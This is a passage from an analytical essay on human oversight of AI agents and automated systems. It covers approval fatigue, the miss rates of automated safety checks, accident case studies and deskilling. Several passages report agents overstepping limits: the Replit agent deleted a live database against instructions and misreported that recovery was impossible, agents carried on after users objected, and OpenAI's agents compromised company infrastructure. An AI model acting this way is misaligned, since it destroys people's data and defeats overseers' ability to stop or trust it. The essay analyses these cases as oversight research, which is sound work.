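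Anthropic benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Low stakes also don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because they were the same throughout. Hasty testers may have got through more requests, though, and so made up more of the later results.

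People also approve individual actions less often as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 per cent by a user's 750th session. Over the same period, users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, up from 5. Anthropic interprets this as a move from human approval to human supervision, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support that. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruptions are evidence that users were paying attention, but not that they would catch a dangerous command.

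Data from outside Anthropic support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people over seven months, through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for open-source projects. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth, while writing 22 per cent fewer comments. They did not become more lenient with code written by people.

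Approval rose with each reviewer's own experience, and the date made almost no difference. Better code from the agents would also explain more approvals and fewer comments, but it should have raised approval over time for new and experienced reviewers alike. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality.

Some users give up on approval because the requests contain so little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as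 a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the job.

### How long it takes to check everything

A person who spends ten seconds checking each action needs 2.8 hours to check 1,000 actions and 27.8 hours, more than a full day, to check 10,000.

Ten seconds is also optimistic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent filled it with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Volunteers who saw only a short description of each action took a median of 16.3 seconds and approved 55 per cent of the unsafe ones.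 Another group also saw the user's original instruction, the history of the file and the combined effect of sending it. Their median was 33.2 seconds, and they approved 24 per cent of the unsafe actions. They also refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

| Actions per day | At 10 seconds each | At 16.3 seconds (short description) | At 33.2 seconds (full context) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
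| 100 | 17 minutes | 27 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 4.5 hours | 9.2 hours |
| 10,000 | 27.8 hours | 45.3 hours | 92.2 hours |

Checking Google's cooling system would take less than three hours a day at the slowest of these speeds, but someone would have to be there every five minutes, day and night. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need almost 12 people checking for eight hours each. If they did as well as the better-informed volunteers, they would still approve about a quarter of the unsafe actions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight on this scale can cancel out the benefit of using an agent. At around a thousand actions a day, supervisors therefore have to switch to checking a sample, relying on alarms or having another machine do the checking.

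Sampling is a good way to measure errors but a poor way to stop them. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 500 of the 10,000 actions, which takes 4.6 hours with full context. If 1 per cent of the actions are faulty, the sample will contain about five of them, and the reviewer will almost certainly learn that something is wrong. But if only one action that day is disastrous, the sample has a 95 per cent chance of missing it.

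Alarms let people concentrate on the actions most likely to be dangerous, but some alarms are false. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an automated check with two stages. The first stage, a quick filter, flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. The second rechecks the flagged actions. Together, the stages flag only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions but miss 17 per cent of dangerous ones.

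Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the quick filter alone, a person would have to read about 850 false alarms, taking nearly eight hours, and the filter would let through fewer than one dangerous action on average. With both stages, the person would read about 40 false alarms in 22 minutes, and one or two dangerous actions would get through. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

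Anthropic's auto mode replaces the user with an automated check for most approvals. When the check blocks an action it classifies as dangerous, Claude looks for another way and turns to the user only after repeated blocks. The check doesn't see Claude's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands that Anthropic planted in its testers' sessions, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6 per cent. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most individual and team customers in August 2026.

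The testers would have added almost nothing to the check. It let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, about 5 per cent. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. The numbers are small, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people with the hardest cases.

This is good evidence for the performance view because it suggests that dropping human approval can make an agent safer if a better check replaces it. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and most real overreach is more ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the check in cases where the extent of the user's permission was deliberately unclear. The check missed many more dangerous actions than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not monitor changes to files. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes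 to production infrastructure.

### When supervision works

A supervisor can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Operators of the Yokkaichi column probably have minutes or longer to respond to most disturbances. Hossain and colleagues' better-informed volunteers needed about half a minute just to decide, so a column operator who gets a clear alarm has a reasonable chance of responding in time. A person supervising a driverless car has a few seconds, as Uber's safety driver did in the fatal crash covered in the next section. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of real incidents, describes agents that finished consequential actions before anyone could reasonably have reacted. People often have longer to correct an agent in office software, because they can undo most of what it does. Anthropic estimated that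 only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible.

People also do better when they can judge the case for themselves. In breast screening, a second reader often checks the first reader's opinion by looking at the same images. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. The second readers were evidently more suspicious of the AI. Even so, final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8 per cent against 85.0 per cent) because it raised too many false alarms for them to correct.

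Warnings can direct a supervisor's attention to the right case. In a later randomised trial with 72 doctors, again with planted errors in three of six cases, half of the doctors saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour reflected the average rating from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. This gain is about half the drop in scores that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The doctors' better supervision also relied on other AI systems to flag which recommendations to check.

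The supervisor's skill and alertness also matter. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal, and in another two it visibly failed the checks. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, compared with 5.8 minutes where they did not.

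| Comparison | Hidden defects fixed |
| --- | --- |
| Beginners | 17% |
| Advanced programmers | 57% |
| First three tasks | 28% |
| Last three tasks, after seeing results for the first three | 51% |
| Straight after a visible failure | 50% |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 9% |

The last two figures come from only 24 and 11 tasks, but the difference is large. A visible failure seems to make people check the next piece of work properly, and a single success may be enough to make them stop. An agent that rarely fails visibly will therefore tend to have inattentive supervisors. In one such case, an application-building agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check with the logic reversed, so that it blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. Nothing in the publishing process caught the error, and more than 170 applications went live with it.

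An employer could use this result by planting harmless errors among the agent's real requests at irregular intervals. This would remind reviewers that errors occur, and the share they caught would give the employer a direct estimate of c, which approval rates can't provide. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. Employers could also ask people to make fewer, larger decisions, since Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, although a person who approves a plan relies on the agent to follow it. A *sandbox*, an enclosed environment where an agent can act freely without affecting anything outside, makes it easier to ask for fewer decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut approval requests by 84 per cent.

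Even a supervisor who notices the problem in time needs a way to stop the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examined 42 incidents in which people failed to regain control of agents with relatively little autonomy. In 25 of them, the agent received the user's objection but carried on or did something worse. Agents may also look for another route after a refusal, because developers design them to work around obstacles. A stop button that only sends the agent a message is therefore much weaker than one that cuts off its access to the valves.

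## Whether accidents lead to correction

When nobody stops a harmful action in time, the accident may still lead the deployer to change how it uses AI. The restraint view depends on this. On that view, a deployer that loses money, customers or a licence is likely to narrow what its AI may do, and other deployers are likely to learn from the accident. On the competition view, the deployer pauses until people stop paying attention, then resumes what it was doing before.

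The cases below involve different technologies. Driverless cars combine learned models with hand-written rules, and coding agents run on large language models. A trading firm's order router and an Australian welfare scheme used fixed rules and no AI, but both are still good evidence on how organisations respond to failure because official investigators have described them in detail.

### Uber and Cruise

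In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber's former chief executive had called self-driving technology a matter of survival for the company, and Waymo was well ahead in developing it. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

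The Volvo's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber's software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not prepared it for pedestrians outside crossings. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could have served as a hard limit on Uber's software. ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash* (2019) notes that this braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

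The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash* reports that she was streaming a television show. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency, and it criticised Arizona's weak oversight.

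Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She is a fairly clear example of a moral crumple zone.

Uber stopped its road tests immediately after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test eight days later. Nine months after the crash, Uber was testing again in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) reports that the company promised in August 2020 to publish more safety information. Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, that December. The NTSB had asked the federal government to review companies' safety plans before they test on public roads, but the crash reports that the road safety regulator made compulsory in 2021 provide information only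 after a crash.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, ran cars with no driver inside who could be blamed for a crash. In August 2023 California let it charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours, although the city's fire department complained that robotaxis got in its way. GM had told investors to expect $1 billion of revenue from Cruise in 2025. On 2 October a car driven by a person hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

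Cruise's staff didn't clearly tell regulators that one of its robotaxis had dragged a pedestrian in an October 2023 crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. The direct penalties were small, including $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

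### Did the safer car firms win?

Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving car companies as evidence that the market rewards safety. They describe Waymo as cautious and open, Cruise and Tesla as more aggressive, and Uber's unit as notoriously lax. Waymo now leads, Cruise is gone and Uber has left the business. They think differences in safety caused much of this, and that regulators contributed because they could revoke a licence at any time.

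Cruise's accident probably did lead to its failure, since it could not carry passengers in its main city without a permit. The evidence that a crash ended Uber's program is weaker, because Uber kept its self-driving unit for almost three years afterward and sold it during the pandemic, when it was short of money. Argo AI, a driverless car company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 without having had a comparable accident, because its owners no longer expected profits soon enough. Waymo has worked on driverless cars since 2009 and has one of the world's richest owners, so it can afford to be cautious. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of safety from the effects of money and an early start.

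In 2026, Waymo kept its robotaxis on freeways for about a month after it began reviewing a safety problem there. It had started offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The following April, its cars started driving into freeway lanes and ramps that were closed for construction. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which shows that Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April, the day after five of them occurred. On 19 May a passenger posted that his car had driven through cones at highway speed and left the police behind, and that he "thought we were about to die" (SFist, 2026).

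Waymo suspended freeway rides that month. In June it recalled 3,871 cars after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). In a recall like this, the owner keeps the car and updates its software. The update did not solve the problem. On 17 November the DMV ordered Waymo off California's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company cited "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Within days Waymo had issued two more recalls, one again for closed freeway lanes and the other because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

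Waymo kept growing between the June recall and the November freeway order. In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Three weeks before the order, it announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas, including the Bay Area (Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

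These events support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of regulation. The DMV acted on Waymo's encounters with construction zones, whereas Arizona acted on Uber only after a death. The DMV could also bar Waymo from freeways while leaving it on city streets, and having that option makes it easier for a regulator to act early. The events give less support to the idea that a safe company corrects itself. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do on ordinary streets, yet the company put them back on freeways before fixing a fault it had known about since April.

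Tesla is the hardest case for the claim that accidents lead to correction. It sold driver assistance to millions of customers, who remained legally responsible for the driving. In August 2025 a Miami jury held the company partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The award came more than six years after the crash and equalled roughly 0.02 per cent of Tesla's market value. By then Tesla had begun robotaxi rides in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began offering some rides with no employee in the car. Tesla is contesting the verdict, and it has far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, so the market may yet punish it, but the largest penalty so far did not stop it from giving its software more control.

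### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges without anyone approving each one. On 1 August 2012, the router lost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, explains how.

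Knight was working to a deadline because the New York Stock Exchange was opening a programme for small investors' orders that day. The SEC had approved the programme only on 3 July. Knight wrote new code for it and installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no procedure required a second person to check.

The eighth server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried a marker that had once switched this function on. The function had originally stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that kept count and didn't retest the function. When the market opened, the server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete, making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

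People were providing some supervision. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally did not read such messages. Senior employees then saw an unusual position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their screen did not display the limit, which was not connected to the router. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

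Knight ended up holding unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, which had grown by an average of nearly $148 million a minute. At that rate, a $2 million limit that automatically cut off the router would have stopped it in about a second. Knight's shutdown of the faulty system within an hour was far too slow to contain harm that grew this fast, though it would be a quick reaction by ordinary standards.

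Knight bore most of the cost of the error itself. It needed a $400 million rescue from investors within a week and merged with another trading firm the next year. The SEC's fine was much smaller, at $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). The unwanted orders gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones.

Knight Capital had received a warning ten months before its August 2012 loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million, about one-sixtieth of the later loss. Knight added safeguards to that system but never asked whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that the firm had "reacted to the events narrowly", changing only what would prevent the same problem from recurring.

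Regulators had also seen the danger before the accident. A rule requiring brokers to have automatic limits had applied to Knight since July 2011, and Knight's staff had decided that the firm complied. The accident led the SEC to enforce that rule for the first time. Under the settlement, Knight had to pay an independent consultant to review how it developed software and connected its limits to its orders.

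### Robodebt

Knight Capital lost its own money, and the losses were obvious within minutes. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they owed the government money, and it ran for more than four years.

Officials at the Department of Human Services designed the scheme for a government that had promised to control spending and reduce debt. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed in February 2015 that they should develop it, and the Cabinet approved it soon afterwards. It accounted for most of the A$1.7 billion that a package of measures was supposed to save over five years. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that its central calculation might not be lawful. The Cabinet proposal did not mention the calculation and wrongly stated that how income was assessed would not change, according to the Royal Commission's account as reproduced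 in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

The system compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in ten fortnights, loses her job and claims benefits for the other sixteen fortnights of the year. The system divides A$13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the sixteen when she earned nothing. If A$500 is enough to reduce her benefit, she gets a bill for money she was entitled to.

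Staff had compared these records for years, but they used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. They checked about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for pay details. From September 2016 the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through its online version.

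Raymond Sun, a lawyer who noted that Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", summed up the Royal Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop" (IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). A person who only approved the debts, without collecting evidence as staff had done before, would probably have made little difference, because the averages looked plausible and the payslips that disproved them were not in the file.

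By January 2017 newspapers had published many stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission thinks the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Ministers attacked the critics instead. When a tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department corrected that person's case but kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible, and the department never asked for a final version. Two court cases forced the government to stop raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019.

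The harm was therefore visible almost three years before the government acted on it. But every false debt counted towards the savings target, and recipients usually could not work out how the department had calculated the amount. Few had the time or confidence to appeal. In the liability calculation, the chance that a victim could prove the case was very low until lawyers combined the claims.

After that the government bore the costs. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.75 billion of debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is more than the whole package was meant to save, but taxpayers are paying it, not the people who approved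 the scheme. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of six people it had investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It decided not to refer anyone for criminal charges and cleared Morrison of corruption, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

General rules have been even slower to arrive. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider one legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government said it would consider both (iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*). Three years later it was still consulting, according to an article published by Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament whose bill would carry out both recommendations. The government's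 drafting office now tells departments that a computer needs express authority in law to make an administrative decision (OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, 2026), but that authority does not make the decision accurate. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, warn that a bill on disability support would allow automated decisions with very few safeguards.

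### Coding agents that damaged live systems

AI agents have had less time to do this kind of damage, and no royal commission has studied them. Most of the public record comes from customers, companies and journalists.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. Although he had told the agent not to change anything, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. Within days the company began separating the databases its agent uses for development from customers' live databases. It also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

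Replit narrowed the agent's permissions where it had failed. Two months later, it released a new version that could work for up to 200 minutes without supervision. These decisions are compatible, since an agent that can't reach live data can work alone more safely. But the new version also gave customers what they were paying for, an agent that needed less attention.

The fix also protected only Replit's customers. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the small software company PocketOS, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds. The agent, made by Cursor and running on a Claude model, had found an access key in an unrelated file. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and the hosting company, Railway, which let the key delete everything without confirmation. Others blamed Crane's company for leaving such a powerful key where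 an agent could find it. Railway recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

Amazon disputes that its agent was at fault. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at its cloud business had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that this was one of at least two such incidents, and that the company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to use AI for coding every week. Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". It said that the engineer had wider permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the outage affected one service in part of China. It denied that the second incident had affected its cloud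 services.

Both accounts of the December outage could be accurate. The engineer's permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. A person with the same permissions could have done it, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault. Amazon responded by requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems, which suggests that it did not regard the outage as only one employee's mistake.

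In March the Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon note had listed AI-assisted changes among the causes of a series of outages at Amazon's shopping business. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. Outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published the records. The dispute shows how hard it is to attribute harm to an agent that works through an employee's account.

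### Where correction came quickly

| Case | System | Time from first clear sign to stopping | Who bore most of the harm | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uber, 2018 | Learned driving system, supervised | About a day | The victim | Tests resumed after nine months; unit sold in 2020 |
| Cruise, 2023 | Learned driving system | 24 days | The victim, then GM | Service ended |
| Waymo on freeways, 2026 | Learned driving system | About six weeks | Passengers and road workers, as risk | Returned to freeways; California ordered it off |
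| Knight, 2012 | Fixed rules | About two hours | The firm | Rescue and merger |
| Robodebt, 2015–19 | Fixed rules | Almost three years | Benefit recipients | Scheme ended; general rules still pending |
| Replit, 2025 | AI agent | Damage done before anyone could act | A customer | Less access to live data, longer unsupervised work |
| Amazon, 2025 | AI agent | 13 hours to restore service | Some customers | Review required for access to live systems |

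Whether an accident leads to correction seems to depend more on how much it hurts the deployer than on how visible it is. Robodebt's problems were public in Australia in January 2017, but the errors were still saving the government money on paper. Knight stopped its router as fast as it could because every minute cost the firm about $10 million. Uber is a partial exception, since it stopped testing at once although someone else had suffered the harm. But it needed the state's permission to test and could expect to lose that permission.

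Correction was also easier when people could tell what had caused the harm. Nobody doubted which company's car had hit Herzberg, whereas welfare recipients could not see how the department had calculated their debts. The Cruise case shows that a deployer may try to obscure its role in an accident if the penalty is large enough. Heavy penalties therefore work best when the deployer can't control what investigators see, for example because they have a right to the full video.

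This pattern rests on only seven cases and could easily be wrong. Robodebt was a government programme and the others were businesses, which may explain some of the difference. The table also includes only cases that somebody eventually noticed, so it leaves out organisations that never discover their systems' errors and therefore take longer than any of these seven to correct them.

The table also overstates how well problems were corrected, because stopping a system is easier than fixing what went wrong. Waymo stopped and then resumed with the same fault. Knight fixed one system but left the others exposed. Australia ended income averaging but did not settle when a computer may decide a claim. Deployers learned even less from one another. PocketOS lost its database nine months after an incident at Replit had shown how that could happen.

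Self-driving cars fit the restraint view best, because a regulator can revoke a company's permit and the company can't sell its product without one. No one licenses coding agents, and their makers fixed particular faults while continuing to give agents more freedom, as Anthropic did when it made automatic checking the default for most Claude Code users. This fits the competition view better, although it may also be the right decision if the new checks are better than the old approvals.

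### Harms that teach too little or too late

Some harms are spread too thinly for anyone to notice. Suppose a bank's new model wrongly raises the share of loan applicants it refuses from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, which looks like any other. An analyst using the usual statistical test would need about 58,000 applications from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The bank has those records but little reason to check them, and a regulator could do so only if it had the right to see them. New York's order that utilities list their uses of AI is a modest step towards such oversight.

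When harm is delayed, the penalty may come after the deployer has moved on to other systems. The Miami verdict against Tesla came more than six years after the crash. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release about 19 in that time, so a court would be judging a system that nobody uses any more. The penalty could still deter the company from similar decisions, provided the managers making them expect to still be there when it is imposed.

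Rare disasters cause a different problem, because the small accidents that come first can make a fault look less expensive than it is. Suppose a fault costs $1 million in 99 accidents out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is about $101 million, but there is a 90 per cent chance that the first ten accidents will all be small. After ten small accidents, a deployer that learns only from experience will conclude that the fault costs $1 million and spend about a hundredth of what it should on prevention. Knight made this mistake when it treated its $7.5 million loss as a problem with test data. Even a large accident may not lead to correction. Regulators let most 737 MAX aircraft keep flying after the Lion Air crash killed 189 people.

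Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that deployers extend AI's authority gradually, so most faults appear while the stakes are low. This argument is good when small failures resemble large ones and someone investigates the small ones together. Waymo's encounters with cones and lorries were useful because they revealed faults that might later kill a road worker. But the Royal Commission warned that future programmes using AI could do worse harm than Robodebt because of the "speed and scale" of deployment (iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). When a system goes from a pilot to 20,000 notices a week, its operators have little time to learn from small failures.

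Learning afterwards is no use when an accident destroys the deployer or does irreparable damage. In such cases, the only evidence available in time comes from near misses, tests and analysis of the safeguards. OpenAI's discovery in July 2026 that its agents had compromised the company's own infrastructure was a warning of this kind. If OpenAI closed only the routes those agents had used, it responded much as Knight did in 2011.

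## Whether control can be taken back

An owner can act on what it learns from an accident only if the operation can still run without the AI. The handover is then an experiment that the owner can end if the results are disappointing. An owner without that option has committed itself to using the AI, perhaps without realising it.

The difference can decide whether a handover is worth making. Suppose a learned controller has a 60 per cent chance of saving a plant $2 million a year and a 40 per cent chance of costing it $3 million a year, and the owner will know which after a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest, an owner who can't go back expects to gain

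0.6 × $20 million − 0.4 × $30 million = $0

An owner who can go back after the first year, at a cost of $1 million, expects

0.6 × $20 million − 0.4 × ($3 million + $1 million) = $10.4 million

The performance view assumes that owners can switch off the AI and keep the operation running. The restraint view needs this too, because a regulator will hesitate to switch off an AI if doing so would also cut off the power. Owners can lose this ability in four ways: operators lose their skill, staff leave, other systems come to depend on the AI, and customers get used to its speed.

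### Doctors who worked without the AI again

The most direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could see how the same 19 doctors performed without it. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

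In the three months before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. With the AI on, they found one in 25.3 per cent of patients, so even with help they did no better than before. According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised and suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

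But the doctors were also much busier. After Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 after it. Hurried doctors may miss more adenomas whether or not they have ever used AI. The biggest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as chance alone would tend to produce. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, was among those who warned against blaming AI alone.

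These doctors had also practised the skill for decades and were unlikely to forget it in three months. If the AI did cause the fall, they had probably become less attentive rather than less able.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial found none. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

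| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors performed about as well after the AI as before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after the AI than before it, with a range from 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. In Poland the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31 per cent. If the two measures are comparable, the Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss of that size unlikely, though it could have missed a smaller one.

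The trials also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that plans to drop its AI. The trial is less helpful to a plant whose controller fails suddenly, because an average over months could hide poor performance in the first week.

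Other studies suggest the same. Okumura and colleagues found no decline in unassisted colonoscopies over three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies.

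These doctors all kept doing colonoscopies, steering the camera and watching the screen, while the operators at Yokkaichi stopped adjusting their valves altogether. The only good way to find out whether those operators could take over after four years is to have them try.

### Staff, software and customers

Operators whose skills have faded can practise, but only if the owner still employs them. Staffing a post around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 35 of them after holidays and sick leave. An owner who hands the post to an AI system and keeps one of the five saves four salaries, but can return to manual control for only about a fifth of the week.

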